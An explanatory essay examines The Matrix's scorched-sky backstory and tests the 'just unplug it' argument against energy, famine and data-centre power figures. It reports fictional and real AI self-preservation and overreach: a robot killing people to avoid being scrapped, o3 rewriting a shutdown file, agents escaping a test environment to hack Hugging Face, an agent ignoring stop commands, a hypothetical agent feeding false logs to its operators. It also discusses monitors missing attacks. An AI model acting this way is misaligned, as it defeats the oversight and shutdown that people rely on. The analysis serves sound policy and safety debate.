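# The Matrix's Scorched Sky and the "Just Unplug It" Argument About AI

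## What the films say about the darkened sky

The unplug argument is the claim that a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is no great threat because it runs on electricity and people can cut the supply. Humans try something similar in the backstory of *The Matrix* (1999), a science-fiction film written and directed by Lana and Lilly Wachowski. At war with solar-powered machines, they black out the sky to cut off the machines' energy. The machines find another energy source and win, and the humans lose the sun. People cite the episode when arguing about whether an AI could be unplugged, so it matters what the humans did and when. The 1999 film covers this in only a few sentences, and most of the detail comes from a 2003 animated short.

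### Morpheus's account

In the film, a programmer known as Neo discovers that his world, which seems to be set in 1999, is a computer simulation called the Matrix. Machines built it to occupy the minds of the humans whose bodies they use for energy. Morpheus, who commands a ship of human rebels, explains this to Neo in a short speech that starts with a caveat: "We have only bits and pieces of information."

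In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus says that humanity celebrated the birth of AI, "a singular consciousness that spawned an entire race of machines", at some point in the early twenty-first century. A war followed. Nobody in Morpheus's time knows which side struck first, but they do know that "it was us that scorched the sky". The machines depended on solar power then, and people believed the machines could not survive "without an energy source as abundant as the sun". The machines survived by drawing electricity and heat from human bodies, together with "a form of fusion". Many viewers have found the physics of this explanation hard to accept. Morpheus puts the present at around 2199 but says he cannot be more exact.

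Morpheus does not tell Neo how the war was going when humans scorched the sky, or whether they had tried anything else first. Someone who knows only this speech could easily assume that scorching the sky was the humans' first move.

At least one member of the crew understood it differently. Probst's (1999) article *The Matrix*, in *American Cinematographer*, quotes a plot summary by the film's director of photography, Bill Pope, in which AI had already taken over the world and then, "In an effort to regain control, humans blacked out the sun". This is thin evidence of what the Wachowskis had in mind, because Pope was paraphrasing someone else's script for a magazine about camerawork. Still, the article came out in April 1999, four years before the longer version of the story, and in both versions the humans were losing, or had lost, before they darkened the sky.

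### The story in *The Second Renaissance*

The longer version is *The Second Renaissance*, a two-part short in *The Animatrix*, a collection of nine animated films that Warner Home Video released in June 2003. Both parts appeared earlier, the first on 4 February 2003, according to IMDb's *The Second Renaissance Part I*, and the second online by 6 May, when martyn s (2003) announced it in *Latest Animatrix Short Released*, a post on Slashdot. Together they run a little under nineteen minutes.

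The short is a history lesson. A visitor to the archive of Zion, the last human city, opens a file, and a glowing female figure called the Instructor narrates it. She says near the start that man made the machine in his own likeness and became "the architect of his own demise".

In the world of the short, robots do the work and people live at leisure. One household robot, B1-66ER, overhears its owner planning to scrap it. It kills the owner, the owner's pets and the mechanic who has come to deactivate it. An earlier comic by the Wachowskis covers the killings in more detail, and Barr, in the episode guide *The Matrix*, names the owner as Gerrard Krause and the mechanic as Martin Koots, of a salvage and repair company called ReTool and Die. The conflict therefore starts with one man's attempt to shut down his robot because he wanted a newer one.

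At the trial, B1-66ER testifies that it did not want to die. Its lawyer, Clarence Drummond, cites the 1857 Dred Scott case, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that no black person could be a citizen. Matrix Resolutions says that in the comic, Drummond argues that the ruling made the Civil War inevitable and asks the jury not to give in to the same prejudice. The jury sides against B1-66ER anyway, and the authorities order it and others like it destroyed. Robots and human sympathisers protest, and the comic includes a news item on a "Million Machine March". Governments and vigilantes respond with lethal force, and the crackdown turns into a general purge of robots.

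The surviving machines leave and settle in the Middle East, where they found their own nation, Zero One (also written 01), which excels at manufacturing. Its goods sell everywhere, its currency rises sharply and the human economies decline. The human nations respond with economic sanctions and a naval blockade. Zero One's ambassadors ask the United Nations for membership and present a plan for stable and civil relations with humanity, but the delegates reject their request. Summaries differ on when this happens. The Matrix 101's *The Animatrix* puts the ambassadors' visit after the blockade, when economic pressure has failed to break Zero One, while Cyberpunk Matrix's *The Second Renaissance* puts the visit before the blockade.

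Part II opens with human forces attacking Zero One in a long nuclear barrage. It fails because, in the Instructor's words, "the machines had little to fear of the bombs' radiation and heat". Person (2003), reviewing *The Animatrix* for Locus Online, found this preposterous. He pointed out that no metal survives the temperature at the centre of a nuclear explosion, and that the line also ignores the blast pressure and the electromagnetic pulse. He is right about the physics, but the plot needs the barrage to fail. Zero One's troops then advance in every direction, and one human territory after another surrenders.

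The human leaders turn to the sky only at this point. The Instructor describes "the destruction of the sky" as "their most desperate strategy yet". The plan, code-named Operation Dark Storm, is meant to "cut the Machines off from the sun, their main energy source", according to a line of narration quoted on the Matrix Wiki. Aircraft spread thick black clouds across the sky, and the human armies launch a last great ground offensive beneath them.

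By this point humans have already tried the purge, the sanctions, the blockade, the nuclear barrage and a conventional war. They attack the machines' energy supply only after the machines have a state, a dominant share of the world's industry and an army that is beating every human army it meets. Dark Storm therefore bears little resemblance to what "unplug" suggests, a person standing next to a computer with a hand on the cable. The machines were once in something like that position, as household servants, and the first attempt to dispose of one ended with two men dead.

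According to Cyberpunk Matrix, the offensive goes well for the humans at first. Then Zero One sends in new machines that no longer look like people. They resemble insects and squid and fight far better, and the humans keep losing while the sky stays dark. Matrix Wiki's *The Second Renaissance* adds that the machines became more energy-efficient as the war went on.

In the Slashdot discussion, a commenter named kammat complained that Part II had skipped the obvious questions, such as whether anyone had debated how long the Dark Storm would last or had a way to clear it afterwards. The complaint is fair, because people need sunlight at least as much as solar-powered machines do. In Morpheus's time, long after the war, the sky is still dark and the last free city lies deep underground, where the earth is warm.

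The war ends at the United Nations building in New York, where the surviving human leaders gather to surrender. The machines' representative signs the document, then demands, "Hand over your flesh and a new world awaits you." A bomb inside the representative's body destroys the building and most of the city.

The machines, which have meanwhile been studying captured soldiers, turn to what the Instructor calls "an alternate and readily available power supply", the electrical, thermal and kinetic energy of the human body. They put the remaining humans into power plants the size of skyscrapers and build the Matrix to keep them docile. Cyberpunk Matrix places this change after the victory. If that order is right, the machines won the war under a black sky before they had found a lasting replacement for the sun, and the human power plants explain how they survived afterwards better than how they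 won.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Morpheus says that nobody knows who struck first, but *The Second Renaissance* leaves little doubt. A robot commits the first killing, but humans carry out the purge, set up the blockade and drop the first bombs. The two versions also differ on where the machines came from. Morpheus speaks of a single consciousness that produced all the others, whereas the robots in the short are consumer products. B1-66ER has a manufacturer, Leyland Enterprises, whose spokesperson talks about the "B1 series" as an ordinary product line.

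The sources give conflicting dates. Morpheus places the birth of AI in the early twenty-first century, while summaries of the short place it in the middle of that century. In the comic, a computer screen dates the Second Renaissance to 2090–2139. The Matrix Wiki takes this to mean that the war began some time after 2139. But the Instructor uses "second renaissance" for the arrangement in which machines live off human bodies, which would mean the war was over by 2139. Cyberpunk Matrix has the humans surrendering around 2199. That contradicts Morpheus's account, in which a man born inside the Matrix had already freed the first rebels and died by then, and others had spent their whole lives searching for his successor. The evidence doesn't establish a firm year for Operation Dark Storm, but most of it fits a date in the first half of the twenty-second century.

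Some summaries describe the short as a record from the machines' own archive, but its first words, quoted in MetaFilter's *Thus did Man become the Architect of his own demise* (2011), are "Welcome to the Zion Archive", and Zion is the humans' city. That makes it odd that Morpheus, who fights for Zion, does not know what is in the file. One Slashdot commenter also questioned whether the last free humans, still at war, would keep a history so forgiving of their enemy. Bright Lights Film Journal's *Masters of anime riff on The Matrix in this sizzling collection* describes "deep sympathy" in the narration. Person took the simple view that the short is the definitive backstory because the Wachowskis wrote it themselves. That seems a better reading than treating the Instructor as an unreliable witness, since the short is the only detailed account of the war and Morpheus admits that he is working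 from scraps.

### Who wrote it, and what the director thought it meant

The story began as a comic, "Bits and Pieces of Information", by the Wachowskis with art by Geof Darrow. It appeared on the official *Matrix* website in 1999 and takes its title from Morpheus's speech. The reader sees the results of a search for "B1 trials" on a Zion Archives terminal: newspaper articles, crime-scene footage and a court transcript. The comic covers the killings, the trial and the first protests, but not the war or the darkened sky.

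The Wachowskis chose Mahiro Maeda, a Japanese director whose most recent work was the submarine series *Blue Submarine 6*, to direct the animated version. Maeda usually wrote his own stories, but he told REDPILL (2000), in *Interview with Mahiro Maeda*, that the Wachowskis already had an outline and that his task was to visualise and expand on it. He sent them some plot ideas. In a later *Interview with Mahiro Maeda* (REDPILL, 2002), he recalled that their feedback made it clear they wanted him to stay closer to their story.

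Doyle's (2003) cover story for *Computer Graphics World*, *The Matrix*, credits the Wachowskis with the script and reports that they closely supervised the whole *Animatrix* project. Maeda remembered a looser arrangement, with very few conversations about the production itself. Either way, the events of the war came from the Wachowskis and much of the imagery from Maeda. He modelled the robots' suffering on photographs and events from history, including the Tiananmen Square crackdown and Auschwitz. He had first thought of following a single character through the events, but used the archive as the point of view to keep a film that felt to him "like a lecture being given by artificial intelligence" from becoming stiff.

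"The robots didn't intend to kill humanity", Maeda told an interviewer in 2002. He said they had tried to build a good relationship with people, and people took revenge on them. Asked who the villain was, he answered that "In this world there are no villains", only differences of position and values, which lead to conflict.

The first statement fits Part I well. The robots serve, flee, trade, and then apply for membership of the United Nations, and they don't try to conquer anyone before the bombs fall. The statement fits less well with the machine representative who signs a peace treaty and then blows up the human delegates.

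## Would blocking the sun have cut off the machines?

Operation Dark Storm could only have worked if the machines ran mainly on sunlight, had no other energy source to switch to, and broke down before they could build one, and if humans could outlast them in the dark. The films support the first condition and give good reasons to doubt the rest.

### How far the machines relied on the sun

The narration in *The Second Renaissance* calls the sun the machines' "main" energy source, so they may have had others. The machines' state, Zero One, could also have rationed its remaining energy by shutting its export factories, which had no customers left, and keeping its army running.

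It is odd that the machines relied so heavily on the sun. A contributor to the fan wiki TV Tropes points out that people in the story had other ways of generating power before the war. Zero One is also in the Middle East, which has about half of the world's known oil as well as plenty of sunshine.

The clouds block sunlight only below them. Another contributor asks why the machines, which need no air, did not collect solar power in space or move to the Moon. Someone replies that the cloud consists of microscopic machines that stop anything from leaving the Earth, and a third fan traces this idea to the commentary track of *The Animatrix*. The same discussion includes the objection that if humans had such a weapon, they could have released it on Zero One and left the sky alone.

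### Human bodies as a power supply

Morpheus tells Neo that a human body produces "over 25,000 BTUs of body heat", according to Scraps from the Loft. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is about 1,055 joules of energy. Morpheus doesn't say how long a body takes to produce 25,000 of them, so the figure means very little. It's like saying a tap delivers 50 litres without saying whether that takes a minute or a week.

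Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day and keeps a steady weight gives off nearly all of that energy as heat, about 8,000 BTU, or 8.4 million joules, a day. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 97 watts, roughly the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. At that rate, a person takes about three days to give off 25,000 BTU. If Morpheus means 25,000 BTU a day, each person in the pods must consume about 6,300 kilocalories daily. If he means 25,000 BTU an hour, each of them gives off as much heat as 75 ordinary people.

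At 100 watts each, eight billion people would produce 0.8 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, more than 200,000 times as much. Zero One can only have captured a small fraction of that, so solar panels make a fairer comparison. In a sunny country, a square metre of panel averages about 40 watts over day and night. Panels covering 20,000 square kilometres, about the size of Wales, would match the body heat of everyone on Earth.

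And the panels would produce electricity, while bodies mostly produce lukewarm heat, which is hard to convert into electricity. The largest share of heat that any engine can convert is the temperature difference between the source and its surroundings, divided by the source's temperature in kelvin. For a body at 37°C in a room at 20°C, that is 17 divided by 310, or about 5.5 per cent. A perfect engine running on all of humanity would yield about 44 gigawatts of electricity. The world's data centres, where AI models run, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, more than the engine could have supplied. Colder surroundings would raise the limit, but then the machines would have to use energy to keep people warm.

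The machines would also have to feed the humans. A body only releases energy it has taken in as food, so the machines must put in at least as much energy as they get out. Morpheus says they liquefy the dead and feed them to the living, but that would supply little of the food they need. An adult body with 10 kilograms of fat and 10 of protein holds about 130,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one person for 65 days. Someone who lives for sixty years eats more than 300 times that. A TV Tropes contributor argues that without food from outside, each new crop of humans would get less nourishment, until they starved in infancy.

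One of several defences from fans compares the pods to power stations, which convert energy rather than create it. Humans might likewise convert organic fuel that the machines cannot use into heat and electricity that they can. The argument is reasonable, but another fan points out that the machines could get more energy by burning the fuel. There would also be little new organic fuel, because nothing grows under a black sky.

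Another fan suggests that Neo's generation learned its physics at school inside the Matrix, where the machines decide what the textbooks contain. Nobody can disprove that, but if energy could come from nowhere, the machines could build perpetual motion machines and would have no use for people. Morpheus could also simply be wrong, but then the Instructor in *The Second Renaissance* would have to be wrong too.

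### "A form of fusion"

The plot depends on Morpheus's brief mention of fusion. Fusion powers the sun, releasing energy by joining light atomic nuclei, such as those of hydrogen. A reactor on Earth would take its fuel from water and other materials, so it would work just as well in the dark.

Once the machines have fusion, they don't need people. The screenwriter John August (2009) quotes Matt Blum of *Wired* in *Why do the machines need humans?* Blum wrote that fusion would be so much more efficient than humans, with all the upkeep they require, that "it's just ridiculous".

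Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated that growing enough crops under artificial light to feed the United States would take almost seven times the country's yearly electricity production, before counting losses. The country generates roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours a year, and its people give off about 300 terawatt-hours of body heat. Machines that grew food this way with fusion power would therefore use about 100 units of electricity for each unit of low-temperature heat they got back.

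August suggests changing the line so that the machines keep humans for their brains, which can imagine and create in ways that silicon cannot. That would fix the physics problem. It would also mean that people supplied no energy and that the machines survived the loss of the sun on fusion alone.

### Who would have run out first

If the machines already had fusion when the sky went dark, Dark Storm was useless from the first day. If they developed it later, the outcome depended on how long they could run without solar power, and neither film gives a figure.

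The humans had some reason to hope that blocking the sun would cut off the machines, because new power plants take a long time to build. The IEA reports that buyers of gas turbines now wait five years or more, and it expects the first small modular reactors, a new type of compact nuclear plant, to start operating commercially only around 2030. A country that ran entirely on solar panels and lost the sun tomorrow could easily collapse before it had built anything else. But Zero One was the best manufacturer in the world, and it kept making new kinds of soldier and winning battles under the black sky, so it must have been getting energy from somewhere.

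Humans were also running out of time because they needed food. Richards estimated how long the United States could live on stored food if all its crops died at once. If they died in September, just before the main harvest, stocks would last 21 to 22 months, provided that people wasted less, kept to 2,100 kilocalories a day and stopped feeding crops to livestock. If they died in December, stocks would last almost 70 months. Most other countries store much less food per person.

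### How people would fare without the sun

Researchers have modelled a milder darkening than the film's scorched sky, caused by nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block some sunlight for years. In 2022 a team of climate and food researchers simulated six such wars, producing between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. They put the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries, then estimated how many calories each country would have once its food stores ran out, assuming that countries stopped trading food.

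The smallest amount of soot cut the calories from the world's main crops by 7 per cent over the first five years, and the largest cut them by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. In the largest case, the bombs killed 360 million people directly, and about 5 billion more had no food by the end of the second year, out of a modelled population of 6.7 billion. These figures already allow for people eating half of the grain that now goes to livestock.

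The review article *Extinction of the human species* reports the team's overall estimates of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. It adds that a rival group expects less soot and a milder outcome. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what people could eat after such a disaster, lists other unknowns, including how much industry and trade would survive.

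Researchers still use the worst case. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses it to estimate long-term skin-cancer deaths, and the estimated effect is 94 per cent smaller after accounting for the population lost to famine.

The rival groups disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce and how far it would spread. Their dispute matters a great deal for nuclear war but hardly affects Dark Storm, because in *The Second Renaissance* humans put the clouds up on purpose and make them thick enough to cut off a solar-powered army's energy. The effects of nuclear soot also fade after about a decade, while the sky in *The Matrix* is still black long after the war. The famine estimates are therefore probably too low for Dark Storm.

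Richards found that some countries might still feed everyone even if every crop died instantly and farming never resumed. The best option for the United States was to grow edible bacteria on natural gas, a technique that companies already use to make animal feed. This would take about 16 per cent of the country's yearly gas production, 6 per cent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of new factories. The bacteria don't provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

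This works only if industry remains intact. Richards assumed undamaged infrastructure and an unharmed population, and chose the United States because it is one of the countries most likely to manage. The humans in *The Second Renaissance*, however, would have had to build a new food industry in under two years, in the cold, while losing a war.

One TV Tropes contributor says that the humans meant to cover only the Middle East and that the cloud then spread out of control. That would make the plan less suicidal, but the contributor gives no source.

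### The same act against today's AI

Today's AI depends on the sun much less than Zero One did. In the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, published in 2025, the agency estimated which fuels generate the electricity that data centres physically use:

| | Coal | Renewables | Natural gas | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 30% | about 27% | 26% | 15% |
| United States | about 15% | 24% | over 40% | about 20% |
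| China | nearly 70% | nearly 20% | a few per cent | nearly 10% |

Renewables include wind and hydropower, so solar panels supply only part of that 27 per cent. In a long darkness wind and hydropower would fade too, because the sun's heat drives the wind and evaporates the water that later fills reservoirs. But even if data centres lost every renewable source, they would keep about 70 per cent of their supply. They use only about 1 per cent of the world's electricity, so the remaining power stations could run them many times over if someone gave them priority.

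Technology companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of what data centres use, but the IEA explains that this power may be generated somewhere else, or at another time of day, while coal or gas keeps the computers running. The agency expects renewables to supply more than a third of data centres' electricity by 2030, with gas at around 30 per cent and coal at about 20 per cent, so most of the supply would still not depend on daylight.

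Many data centres also have batteries and backup generators, and some developers are building gas-fired plants on site. The batteries would not last through a long darkness, but the gas plants could keep running as long as fuel arrived.

Blocking the sun would hurt people far more than machines, because it would destroy nearly every crop but cut data centres' electricity by only about a quarter. AI would probably fail eventually too, because it still depends on people to mine coal, maintain pipelines and repair the grid, and they could not do that for long without food.

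## How the scorched sky is used in arguments about unplugging AI

Clear examples of people citing the scorched sky in response to proposals to unplug an AI are hard to find, though it seems an obvious thing to mention. One is an 18 March column about autonomous weapons in Stuff (2026), a South African technology magazine. The columnist defends Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, for refusing to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons, but first runs through some famous films. In *The Matrix*, the columnist writes, humans "blacken the sky" to deny the machines solar power, and the machines turn to using people as batteries. The columnist's moral is that whenever people give AI enough intelligence, or access to the launch button, "the machines respond by obliterating us".

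The remark in the Stuff column is a one-sentence aside, and the columnist doesn't discuss whether unplugging works or mention that humans drop the first bombs in *The Second Renaissance*. Later, the columnist imagines chatbots wiping people out in a fight over scarce energy, apparently without connecting this to the film.

Other writers on AI discuss *The Matrix* without mentioning the scorched sky. Caddy's 2023 article *What the Best Sci-Fi Franchise of the Century Got Right (and Wrong)* covers the human batteries and the risk of losing control of AI. Weird Things' *dissecting the sentient robots of modern sci-fi* retells the whole war and argues that humans would have won it with ten or twelve large nuclear warheads. Komando's 2026 column *"We'll just unplug it" isn't a plan* is the most likely place to find the episode, but it mentions *The Matrix* only as an example of the wrong way to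 think about AI.

People who want a film about an AI resisting shutdown usually pick *The Terminator*. In *Terminator 2*, the military AI Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. According to *The Real Skynet Trap* (Thorne, 2026), versions of that story now feature in serious debate about AI. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Star's article on the incident, *'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), took its headline from the films. The darkened sky in *The Matrix* may well come up in forum threads and comments, but it is not a stock example as Skynet is.

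### What the unplug argument assumes

The everyday version of the unplug argument is that "an AI is just a computer system designed by people", as *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a Vox article, puts it, so people could just turn it off. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an Axios article, quotes President Trump as saying there will always be "something to stop them". *If A.I. starts to go off the rails* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a *New Yorker* cover that shows the opposite view, with a man in a lab coat pulling as hard as he can at a plug that won't come out.

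For unplugging to work, five things have to be true:

1. People can find the machine, including every computer it runs on.
2. They can reach its power supply, and the machine has no other.
3. They can act before it is too strong to stop.
4. Whoever controls the switch agrees to use it.
5. They can bear the cost of the shutdown.

**Finding the machine** is easy in *The Second Renaissance* because Zero One is a city in a known place. A modern AI system can run on many computers at once, and Axios concludes that "There's no single plug to pull." Engineers build large services this way so that one broken machine doesn't take everything down. Software is also easy to copy. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a rogue AI could run in smaller and more numerous places than those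 that could have produced it. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can move to new computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

Unplugging an AI also requires someone to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic tested its automated monitor on the same 40 simulated attacks ten times. According to Axios, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of them in all ten.

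Operation Dark Storm fails most plainly at cutting off the machines' power, because they switch to another source. Data centres already do this on a smaller scale. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

A system might also interfere with the switch. Komando describes an experiment in which Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems, warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one, and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 rewrote the shutdown file anyway in 7 runs out of 100, while models from Google, Anthropic and xAI let the shutdown happen every time. However, the switch in this experiment was software, and a model can't undo a cut cable by rewriting a file.

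The order of events in *The Second Renaissance* undermines the premise that people would **act in time**, since humans attack the machines' energy supply only as a last resort. A real AI could leave people much less time, especially if it helped to build its own successors or spread by copying itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). An AI can also gain power slowly without people noticing until it is too late.

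**Agreeing to act** hardly comes up in the story, which shows no argument over whether to scorch the sky. In practice, the "we" in "we can just unplug it" would include a company losing its main product, customers who had built their work around it, and perhaps users who thought of it as a friend. Governments also have rivals to think about. When the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, the objection in the headline of Hale's (2026) report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, was that a country could shut down its own AI and still face systems built in the United States. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable AI could cause the disagreement by persuading or deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

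Dark Storm also undermines the other premise, that people could **bear the consequences** of a shutdown, since they need the sun to eat. A real shutdown might also do too much harm, though for a more ordinary reason. In Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?*, Stephen Saunders discusses *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film in which a supercomputer uses nuclear missiles to stop its creators from interfering. Saunders thinks a modern AI wouldn't need missiles if it were already running the power grid and the communications networks, because nobody could cope with turning it off.

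The human nations in *The Second Renaissance* depend on Zero One's goods too, but this makes them resentful, not careful.

The story is relevant to an AI's power supply, when people try to cut it off, and what they lose by doing so. It has almost no bearing on finding the machine or getting people to agree to shut it down, which may be the harder problems with a real AI.

### Two other attempts to cut the power

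The idea is much older than *The Matrix*. In *Last and First Men* (1930), a fictional history of the future, the British writer Olaf Stapledon imagined rulers called the Great Brains, which are human brains grown in laboratories. The first successful one fills a concrete turret about forty feet across. Electric pumps supply the brains with blood, so they could be unplugged.

The Great Brains rule ordinary people for thousands of years. When they order the slaughter of all "useless" animals, most of their subjects rebel. The rebels point out that they need only "cut a few electric cables" running from underground power stations. A few of the Brains control their own wind or water power, but even these still need people to bring them food.

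The attendants who could cut the cables refuse because they have spent their lives serving the Brains and are devoted to them. The farm workers try the slower method of withholding food, and it nearly succeeds. Some of the Brains starve, and their servants begin to change sides. But the Brains have been secretly breeding a new kind of human whose minds they can control at a distance, and at the last moment they send out an army of these humans. Within months the army has killed everyone else except a few people whom the Brains keep in cages for experiments.

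In Stapledon's story, cutting off the Brains' supplies eventually works, but only as part of a terrible war. The Brains later create another human species, which turns on them, and in the war that follows the Brains are "starved or blown to pieces". Cutting off their supplies had been physically possible all along, but the first rebellion failed because the people nearest the cables wouldn't act and because hunger worked too slowly.

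In *WarGames* (1983), a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, comes close to starting a nuclear war. Computational Complexity's *War Games* (2023) quotes the scene in which a general demands, "Just unplug the goddamn thing!" Someone explains that the computers in the missile silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that an enemy had destroyed NORAD and launch their missiles.

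The blogger at Computational Complexity would have unplugged the silo computers in *WarGames* too, but adds that this "wouldn't have kept the movie going". A commenter replies that the film addresses this: there are more than a thousand missiles and no time to disarm them. The commenter would instead lower the military alert level, because the system accepts a launch code only at the highest level. Nobody in the film doubts that the computer could be unplugged. The danger comes from the missiles that people connected to it long before it misbehaved.

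### The best case for unplugging

However intelligent an AI is, its chips need electricity to run. Zero One had its own territory, factories and army, whereas today's AI runs in buildings that people own and on power they supply. Weird Things' *ok, who unplugged the matrix?* advises anyone facing robot overlords to "be sure to unplug them", and argues that such machines would need humans to repair them and provide their energy. Parts of the post are outdated, including the claim that a machine can approach a problem in only one way, but its point about repairs and energy still holds.

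Shutting down AI already works on a small scale. In early 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave as intended, watched her own agent start deleting her emails in bulk. It kept going despite repeated instructions to stop, so she stopped it with what Fortune (2026) calls "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug". Fortune reasonably presents this as a warning about rogue AI, but a sceptic can point out that the shutdown worked.

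A sceptic needs to show only that unplugging would stop the kinds of AI that are likely to come first, not every imaginable kind. Colgan and colleagues describe such a case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent. But the hardware is at a physical address, and cutting all power to it would stop the agent if the agent has no copies elsewhere.

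The same paper concludes that US officials could not lawfully do this fast enough today. The main obstacles are backup generators, slow courts and unclear legal authority, all of which people could deal with in advance. Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, wants simple mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, that would trip by themselves in an emergency, so nobody would have to agree to a shutdown at the time. But they would also cut power to the internet, so a false alarm would be very expensive.

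People may also have more time to unplug an AI than pessimists expect. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios. A day would be plenty of time to shut the agents down if the team knew which computers to switch off.

This is a good argument against treating every rogue AI as unstoppable. The scorched sky does little to weaken it, because the humans in *The Second Renaissance* were fighting a country, while nobody in the data-centre example has to get past an army to reach the breaker. The argument is much weaker when the system has already spread or nobody has noticed it.

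### Four lessons from the same story

The most obvious lesson of the scorched sky is that capable machines will find another source of energy if they lose one, but the story doesn't show that they could. However clever a machine is, it can only switch to a supply that exists or that it has time to build. Zero One found one because the Wachowskis wrote it into the story. A TV Tropes contributor calls even the city's peacetime economy "completely ludicrous", arguing that a single city would have neither the fuel nor the space to power factories for the whole world. The general point stands, though the objection about fuel is odd for a city in the oil-rich Middle East.

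A second reading is that people should shut a dangerous AI down early or not at all, because Dark Storm came far too late, after the machines had an army. But B1-66ER's owner did try early, and the attempt set off the conflict. There is also little evidence of danger early on, so a policy of shutting down anything suspicious would mostly shut down harmless systems. And when the early chance has passed, a late attempt with poor odds may still be better than giving up.

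On another reading, the scorched sky shows that desperate measures hurt people most, and famine estimates for a darkened world support this. The strongest objection is that the harm depends on the target. Every crop needs sunlight, but very few people would go hungry if one data centre lost power. The story is a good argument against stopping a machine by attacking something everyone needs more than the machine does, but not against a shutdown that affects only the machine.

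Another view is that the war came from refusing the machines' peace offers, which fits what Maeda said about the robots' intentions. *By amplifying human intelligence*, an online essay, comes close to this view. It sets the ambassadors' plea at the United Nations beside a real speech there by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who predicted that superintelligent systems "will do our bidding and remain under our control". The essay recommends developing AI responsibly and through international cooperation.

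The objection is that the delegates had no way to tell whether the machines were sincere. Viewers believe the machines because the narrator calls them "loyal and pure", but a real government would have no narrator. TV Tropes' *The Second Renaissance is propaganda by the humans* sets out a fan theory that Zion's leaders made up the record to discourage surrender and blame the old United Nations. That theory is a stretch, but without the narrator, little supports the lesson. The machines' last visit to the United Nations, when they brought a bomb, weakens it further.

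People can cite the same nineteen minutes of animation to argue either that the humans should have shut the machines down sooner or that they should have made peace with them.

### A plot is not evidence

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, called the underlying mistake generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating something a writer made up as if it had happened. The machines in the 1999 film survive the loss of the sun because the plot depends on their being in charge. Real AI would be no easier to unplug if the Wachowskis had written a human victory instead.

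Art Of The Diligent's *Artificial Intelligence The Second Renaissance* (2025) mistakenly calls the two shorts "premonition and prophecy". In IBM's *Modern solutions could save the day in many AI disaster films*, Phaedra Boinodiris of IBM Consulting complains that films can also draw attention to the wrong problems.

The objection is right about predictions, since seeing a machine victory in a cartoon is no reason to think a real one more likely. But the short form of the unplug argument is a deduction from the premise that AI runs on electricity to the conclusion that people can stop it by cutting the supply. One possible counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Zero One ran mainly on sunlight and kept going after people blocked the sun. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the machine has no substitute energy source.

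Human batteries are physically unworkable, but the reply to "just unplug it" only requires that the machines have another power source, such as fusion or a diesel generator. The unplugging argument also assumes that the person next to the cable is willing to cut it, and Stapledon's attendants show how that could fail. *WarGames* illustrates a third assumption, that cutting the power won't cause something worse. Whether any of these premises holds for a particular AI depends on its data centre, the people who run it and what they have connected to it.

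## What shutting down a real AI at any cost would involve

People use "unplugging" to mean either an operator stopping a system on its own servers, which is routine, or a last-resort shutdown, which means trying to stop an AI by disabling infrastructure that people also depend on. A last-resort shutdown would make sense only against a rogue AI, one that the people responsible for it can no longer control, and only if it had spread across many machines.

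Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, who says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." He says doing the same thing worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

### Stopping a system on its own servers

Companies already sell tools for shutting off AI agents. Axios reports that one from Salesforce's MuleSoft blocks the passwords and other credentials an agent needs, and can halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account. AI developers also stop their own models. OpenAI paused an unreleased model in July 2026 after it got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

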